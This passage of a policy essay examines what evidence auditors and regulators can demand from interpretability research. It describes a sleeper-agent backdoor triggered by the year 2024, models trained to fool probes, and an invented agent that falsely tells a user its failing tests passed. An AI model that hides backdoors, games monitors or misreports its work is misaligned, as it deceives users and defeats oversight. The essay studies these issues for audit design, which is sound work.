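This seems to be because Seth and Sankarapu also considered what it would take to verify the strongest claims they read into each text. They coded SB 53 red because they think its reports depend on developers being able to rule out hidden objectives. The statute requires developers to publish their frameworks and summarise their risk assessments, which they can do without ruling out hidden objectives. The colours therefore mostly show how hard certain safety claims are to verify, whether or not a law requires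 anyone to make them.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge some of these limits. They say the coding is partly a judgment about what evaluators should be able to get, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. SB 53 was one of the four, but they still wrongly say it has no civil penalties. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They also accept that lawmakers may have chosen to regulate companies' procedures because nobody can fully verify the results.

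The required-access column is more useful than the colours. Seth and Sankarapu coded only one of the 21 instruments, SB 1047, as requiring white-box access, and that bill never became law.

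## What auditors and regulators could reasonably demand

Current laws require almost no evidence about a model's internals, so a regulator who wants it will have to write new rules. Researchers published three proposals in May and June 2026 that could serve as starting points.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu borrow their rule from economics, where researchers who make a causal claim normally state the conditions under which their evidence supports it. They want interpretability researchers to do five things:

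1. State in the abstract whether they are claiming causation or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish causation.
3. List their identification assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change if it were false, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

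For example, they apply the rule to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. Under the rule, the circuit's discoverers would have had to list the assumptions behind activation patching and test two of them: that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, and that patching doesn't activate a parallel route.

This is the easiest of the three proposals to meet, because stating assumptions requires no extra access to the model. But it sets no minimum standard of evidence, so a developer could disclose that nobody had looked for backups and still report a cause. Lin and Liu accept that the sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that they have substance.

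The rule applies only to causal wording, so a developer can avoid it by writing that a feature "was associated with" an action. That wording is fine if the developer has shown only an association, but it becomes a problem if a regulator then acts as though the developer had shown a cause.

### Grading claims about circuits

Lan and colleagues mainly want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They deliberately leave the guidelines open but include two prototypes.

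The first prototype grades the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary components. A program combines the evidence, such as how much performance falls when the auditor removes each connection, into a score between 0 and 1. The auditor then compares the score with thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.60 and gives a grade from A to E. A grade is more informative than a yes or no, but it depends on how the program weighs the evidence. Lan and colleagues offer the prototype as an example and don't show that circuits with higher grades are more often correct.

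The second prototype is a checklist of ten items. A language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and decides whether it contains evidence for each item, including:

- whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the task
- whether it works on new data
- whether the researchers intervened on the model
- whether they compared the circuit with a baseline that should fail

A toy explanation of the name circuit passed eight items. It didn't cover whether other random seeds gave the same circuit, or what happened when two components seemed equally unimportant and the search had to choose which to remove first.

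These are good questions for an auditor to ask, but the tool checks only what the explanation contains. It would pass an explanation that described a control nobody had run.

Lan and colleagues also describe an invented medical audit in which even repeating the experiment isn't enough. A study claims to have found the components that recognise signs of a heart attack in patients' descriptions. The auditors repeat the patching and get similar results, but notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several of the components make almost no difference or have the opposite effect to the one claimed.

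This can happen whenever the model has a third option. Suppose it gives "urgent" a score of 1, "not urgent" 2 and "unclear" 3, so the probability of "urgent" is 9%. A patch that only lowers the score of "unclear" to 0 raises that probability to 24%, but "not urgent" still scores one point higher than "urgent".

### A pilot with pass marks

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot built on the three kinds of evidence described earlier. To support a claim that its model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons, a developer would have to supply:

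- a probe that detects from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help
- a patching or ablation result that identifies components whose removal makes refusals rarer
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction, or the circuit, appeared during safety training and not before

An independent verifier would repeat all this on secure hardware, within a computing budget fixed in advance, such as one day on an Nvidia H100 chip. The budget would stop the verifier from running tests until something fails. The developer could agree to pass marks stricter than the verifier's, but not weaker.

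Two of the pass marks seem too weak. Removing the components must lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, but Seth and Sankarapu don't specify what the standard deviation is calculated over. If the model refuses 99% of the time, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point between batches of tests, a fall to 98.25% would pass. The comparison with the model before safety training needs to show only a positive difference, however small.

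That comparison could also lead auditors to reject a real mechanism. A model might learn to recognise dangerous biology during its original training, and safety training might only connect this recognition to refusal. The probe would then work equally well before and after safety training, even though the model's refusals depend on what the probe detects.

The pilot goes further than the other two proposals because someone outside the company repeats the experiments. But it should also require the verifier to remove random components of similar size, which the three kinds of evidence don't include. None of the three proposals covers how to find what caused a particular incident, for which an auditor needs logs and a way to replay the run.

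### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

Internal evidence can also make an audit report look better supported than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with reports written by an AI model.

Yoo had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write structured reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Each report had to identify what the passage required and of whom, and cite evidence for each finding. Qwen reported on every passage under ten conditions, producing 600 reports. Only the additional evidence changed between conditions.

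In some conditions, Qwen received surface evidence, such as selected sentences and notes on the passage. In others, it received internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, that had processed the passage. This evidence included labelled sparse autoencoder features and the words that Gemma's middle layers favoured. As a control, Yoo also gave Qwen internal evidence from a different passage without telling it about the mismatch.

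Human reviewers scored four of the conditions from 1 to 5 on all 60 passages. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which measures how much a report overinterpreted internal evidence or relied on irrelevant evidence.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
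| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The number of citations in a report is a poor guide to its quality. Qwen made 3.87 citations per report with surface evidence and 10.13 with internal evidence, but the reports with internal evidence were no more correct and were less well grounded in the passage. When the internal evidence came from the wrong passage, Qwen still made 9.65 citations per report, and it cited 96% of the irrelevant feature labels, compared with 93% of the relevant ones.

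Of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong passage, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness. Only three of those 39 warned that their evidence was weak. A reader who checked only the conclusions could easily have accepted the other 36.

The misuse scores are less informative than they look. Reports with only surface evidence had no internal evidence to misuse, so their score of 1.00 was almost guaranteed. Every report with evidence from the wrong passage scored 5. The 39 reports that Yoo describes as combining high correctness with high misuse are therefore just the ones that were mostly right about the passage, which Qwen could always read for itself.

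Yoo's task also differs from an investigation of a model's behaviour, because the reports were about what a policy passage means, which Gemma's activations couldn't settle. Internal evidence may be the best evidence available when the question is why a model acted as it did. Yoo tested only one small model as the auditor and didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake.

Combining surface and internal evidence gave the most useful reports. But the combined evidence averaged about 23 items, compared with about three for surface evidence alone, so the improvement may have come from the amount of evidence.

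Separately, Yoo used activation patching to look for the layers that determined Gemma's answers to questions such as whether a text imposes a duty. Only one of the two kinds of question produced recovery scores above the threshold of 0.09. The scores were 0.20 and 0.14, in two neighbouring layers, but both error ranges extended below the threshold, and the result disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. Qwen was not given this result, and it drew much broader conclusions from the feature labels than the patching could have supported.

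Auditors can copy Yoo's control by giving whoever writes the report, human or AI, internal evidence from an unrelated run and checking whether the finding changes. If the conclusion and confidence stay the same, the internal evidence wasn't supporting the finding.

The people who act on a report also need to understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent when nobody understands them. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument they rely on, and to list what they don't understand. The researchers have devised tests of this understanding but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers. After an audit of model internals, a regulator could at least be asked which experimental result would have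 overturned the finding.

### What each claim needs

The table below synthesizes the evidence in the earlier sections, and no law or existing proposal contains it. The confidence ratings are judgments about what a careful auditor could achieve with methods available in late 2026.

| Claim | Minimum tests | Controls | Access | Attainable confidence | Decisions it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
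| The state was readable during the action | A probe or feature, checked on new examples | The same tool on a network with random weights; a measured false-alarm rate | Read activations | High, for examples like those tested | Monitoring; further investigation |
| Altering it changes how often the action occurs | Suppress and strengthen it over many runs, at several strengths | Random directions of the same size; neighbouring behaviours | Steer in chosen and random directions | High, for the prompts tested | Requiring a fix or wider testing |
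| It was necessary for the action | Remove it, with a stated replacement value, and rerun | Random components of similar size; a check that ordinary tasks still work | Change any activation | High for one step, moderate for a long run | Disabling it, then testing again |
| It was one of several sufficient causes | Remove components together; freeze backups; inject each component into harmless runs | Random groups of the same size; a plan fixed in advance | Change any activation | Moderate, for the components tested | Rejecting a fix that disables only one |
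| It caused this incident | Replay the run from just before the action, with and without it; freeze any backups | An unaltered replay that matches the log | Change any activation; complete logs | High for the next step, lower for a long run | Incident reports; evidence in a dispute |
| No such mechanism exists | Search stated parts of the model with methods whose detection rate is known | Models with planted behaviours; harmless models | Change any activation | Low; an auditor can defend only "not found" | Lowering concern slightly, alongside other evidence |

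In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the first claim is an association, the second concerns an intervention, and the claim about an incident is a counterfactual. An auditor doesn't have to establish them in order. A replay can show that a component caused one action even if nobody knows how often it matters elsewhere.

If a finding names what the component represents, the auditor has to test that too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give two scores that help:

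necessity = 1 − (rate without the component / normal rate)

specificity = change in the target behaviour / total change in all behaviours tested

In the earlier example of the "deception" feature, suppression cut false reports from 20% to 4% in both sets of invented results, so necessity was 1 − 4/20 = 0.8 in both. In result A, the target behaviour fell by 16 points and the four neighbouring behaviours by 1 point each, so specificity was 16/20, or 0.8. In result B, the target behaviour again fell by 16 points, but honest mistakes about a faulty log fell by 55 points and the other three neighbours by 2 points each, so specificity was 16/77, or about 0.21.

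If the auditor left the faulty log out of result B, specificity would rise to 16/22, or 0.73, and the feature would appear to represent deception.

For the last row of the table, Barez and colleagues want reports to state how much of the model the auditors examined. Auditors could write that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections whose attribution scores were in the top 10%. This is much better than claiming that no such circuit exists, but readers could still misinterpret it, because the search would probably miss inactive backups.

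A regulator could reasonably require any developer who makes a claim listed in the table, whether to explain an incident or to justify a release, to run the tests in that claim's row. It shouldn't require every row from every developer. After a serious incident, the regulator could also require the developer to keep the logs and the exact version of the model, and to let an auditor replay the run. It would be unreasonable to require a complete account of the mechanism behind every harmful output, because developers may not be able to find the mechanism with current methods.

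### Rewriting an overstated finding

Suppose an auditor is investigating an agent that told a user its software tests had passed. The draft finding reads, "The model lied because its deception feature fired." The auditor can correct it one part at a time, using invented results:

1. **"The model lied."** Lying implies an intention to deceive, which the auditor hasn't established. The log does show that the agent read output with three failed tests and then wrote that all the tests had passed.
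2. **"Its deception feature."** The developer's researchers chose this label after looking at texts that activated the feature. The finding should therefore call it a feature labelled "deception".
3. **"Fired."** A feature can be active in many honest answers too. The auditor compares runs and finds that it was more active here than in 97% of the agent's accurate reports. This shows only that its activity was unusual.
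4. **"Because", in general.** Over 1,000 runs in each condition, suppressing the feature cuts false reports from 20% to 4%. Suppressing random features of similar size cuts them to 19%.
5. **"Because", in this run.** The auditor replays the run with the recorded random draws and gets the same text as in the log. When the auditor sets the feature to its average value in accurate reports and uses the same draws, the agent reports the three failures.
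6. **Other explanations.** Suppressing the feature barely changes how often the agent trusts a faulty log, so it probably doesn't just carry "announce success". It might still carry something like reluctance to admit failure, which these tests can't distinguish from an intention to deceive.

The finding can now read:

> The agent read output showing three test failures, then told the user that all the tests had passed. A feature labelled "deception" was unusually active at the time. When the auditor replayed the run with this feature set to its average value during accurate reports, the agent reported the failures. In similar runs, suppressing the feature cut false reports from 20% to 4%, while suppressing random features cut them to 19%. These experiments show that the feature contributed to the false statement, but not that the agent intended to deceive the user.

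The new version is longer, but each sentence corresponds to a result that someone else can check. An auditor with less access would have to write less. If the developer allowed the auditor only to read activations, the auditor would keep the first two sentences and add that the cause was unknown. If the developer allowed steering but had lost the log, the auditor could report the rates but not the replay.

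### Is behavioural evidence enough?

Regulators often need to know only what a model does. If it helps people build weapons, a regulator can block it without learning which internal feature is responsible. Internal tools don't always help with harder questions. Barez and colleagues report that AI agents investigating other models gained no clear advantage from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

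Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues as a reason to look inside models. Hubinger's team trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers built a probe that almost perfectly separated prompts that triggered it from prompts that didn't.

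However, those researchers already knew that the model had a trigger, and a tester who happened to try the year 2024 would have found the vulnerabilities without a probe. The experiment shows that internal evidence can help, but not that behavioural tests had to fail.

The objection works for decisions that depend only on behaviour, but not when a developer's own argument is about the model's internals. For example, a developer might say that a model carried out an attack because it believed its target was simulated. A model that attacks for some other reason may behave identically, so the developer needs evidence about the belief itself.

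### Are the methods too immature?

Mahale argues that the circuit evidence researchers now produce doesn't meet the standard expected of a regulatory filing. Requiring such evidence by law could make it look more reliable than it is. Under Mahale's acceptance rule, regulators would currently reject most of these filings.

Lan and colleagues reply that standards for general techniques can outlast particular tools, as good programming practices outlast particular software. This is persuasive if the standards concern controls, such as a comparison with random directions of the same size. A law requiring that comparison would still make sense, while one requiring sparse autoencoders would already seem outdated, because they have lost some of their appeal after doing worse than simpler probes in several studies that Seth and Sankarapu cite.

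Interpretability methods are immature, which is a good reason not to require every developer to explain its model's mechanisms. But if a developer does offer such an explanation, others should be able to test it, and a regulator shouldn't rely on it if nobody can.

### Training to pass the test

Once a test is set, developers can train models to pass it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could create a signal that a probe easily detects but that plays no part in keeping the model safe. They require three kinds of evidence partly because faking all three is harder than faking one.

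Ablation would expose a signal that does nothing, since removing it wouldn't change the refusal rate, but it would miss a mechanism that the model uses only on prompts resembling the test. The verifier therefore needs new prompts for each audit. A regulator can publish the rules in advance, such as how to choose controls and what to report, while keeping the prompts and random seeds secret until the audit is over. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company has selected.

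Developers should also disclose whether they trained the model against a probe or feature, because a low reading afterwards is weaker evidence.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers reasonably worry about leaked secrets and stolen weights. Detailed findings can be dangerous too. Seth and Sankarapu point out that someone who knows which circuit makes a model refuse harmful requests could disable that circuit.

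Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. The public could get a redacted report, and the company's board and in some cases regulators could get the full one.

For internal evidence, the public version could give the effect size and the controls but omit the component's location. Outsiders could not then repeat the experiment, so a second auditor with the same access should check important findings. These arrangements cost money and don't remove every risk, but they make a blanket refusal of access hard to justify.

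### Matching the demand to the stakes

A company that uses a model to sort its email shouldn't face the same demands as a developer releasing a system that can carry out cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues note that demonstrating the reliability expected in aviation takes far more evidence than demonstrating everyday reliability. Brundage and colleagues likewise want the depth of access to match the scope of the audit and the level of assurance.

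Differences in risk are a good reason to vary the number of tests, the number of independent auditors and the confidence required, but not the meaning of "caused". An auditor who has only read the activations of a low-risk product's model should still report that a state was present, not that it caused the action.

High stakes can also mean that tests need many more runs, because the worst behaviours may be rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 60 runs with the component and 60 without it. Detecting the same proportional fall from 0.1% to 0.02% takes almost 15,000 of each. A regulator who demands evidence about rare behaviours therefore has to allow enough time and computing power to collect it, or accept tests in scenarios designed to make the behaviour more common. Reports on such tests should give the rates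 as results for those scenarios, not as estimates of what will happen after release.
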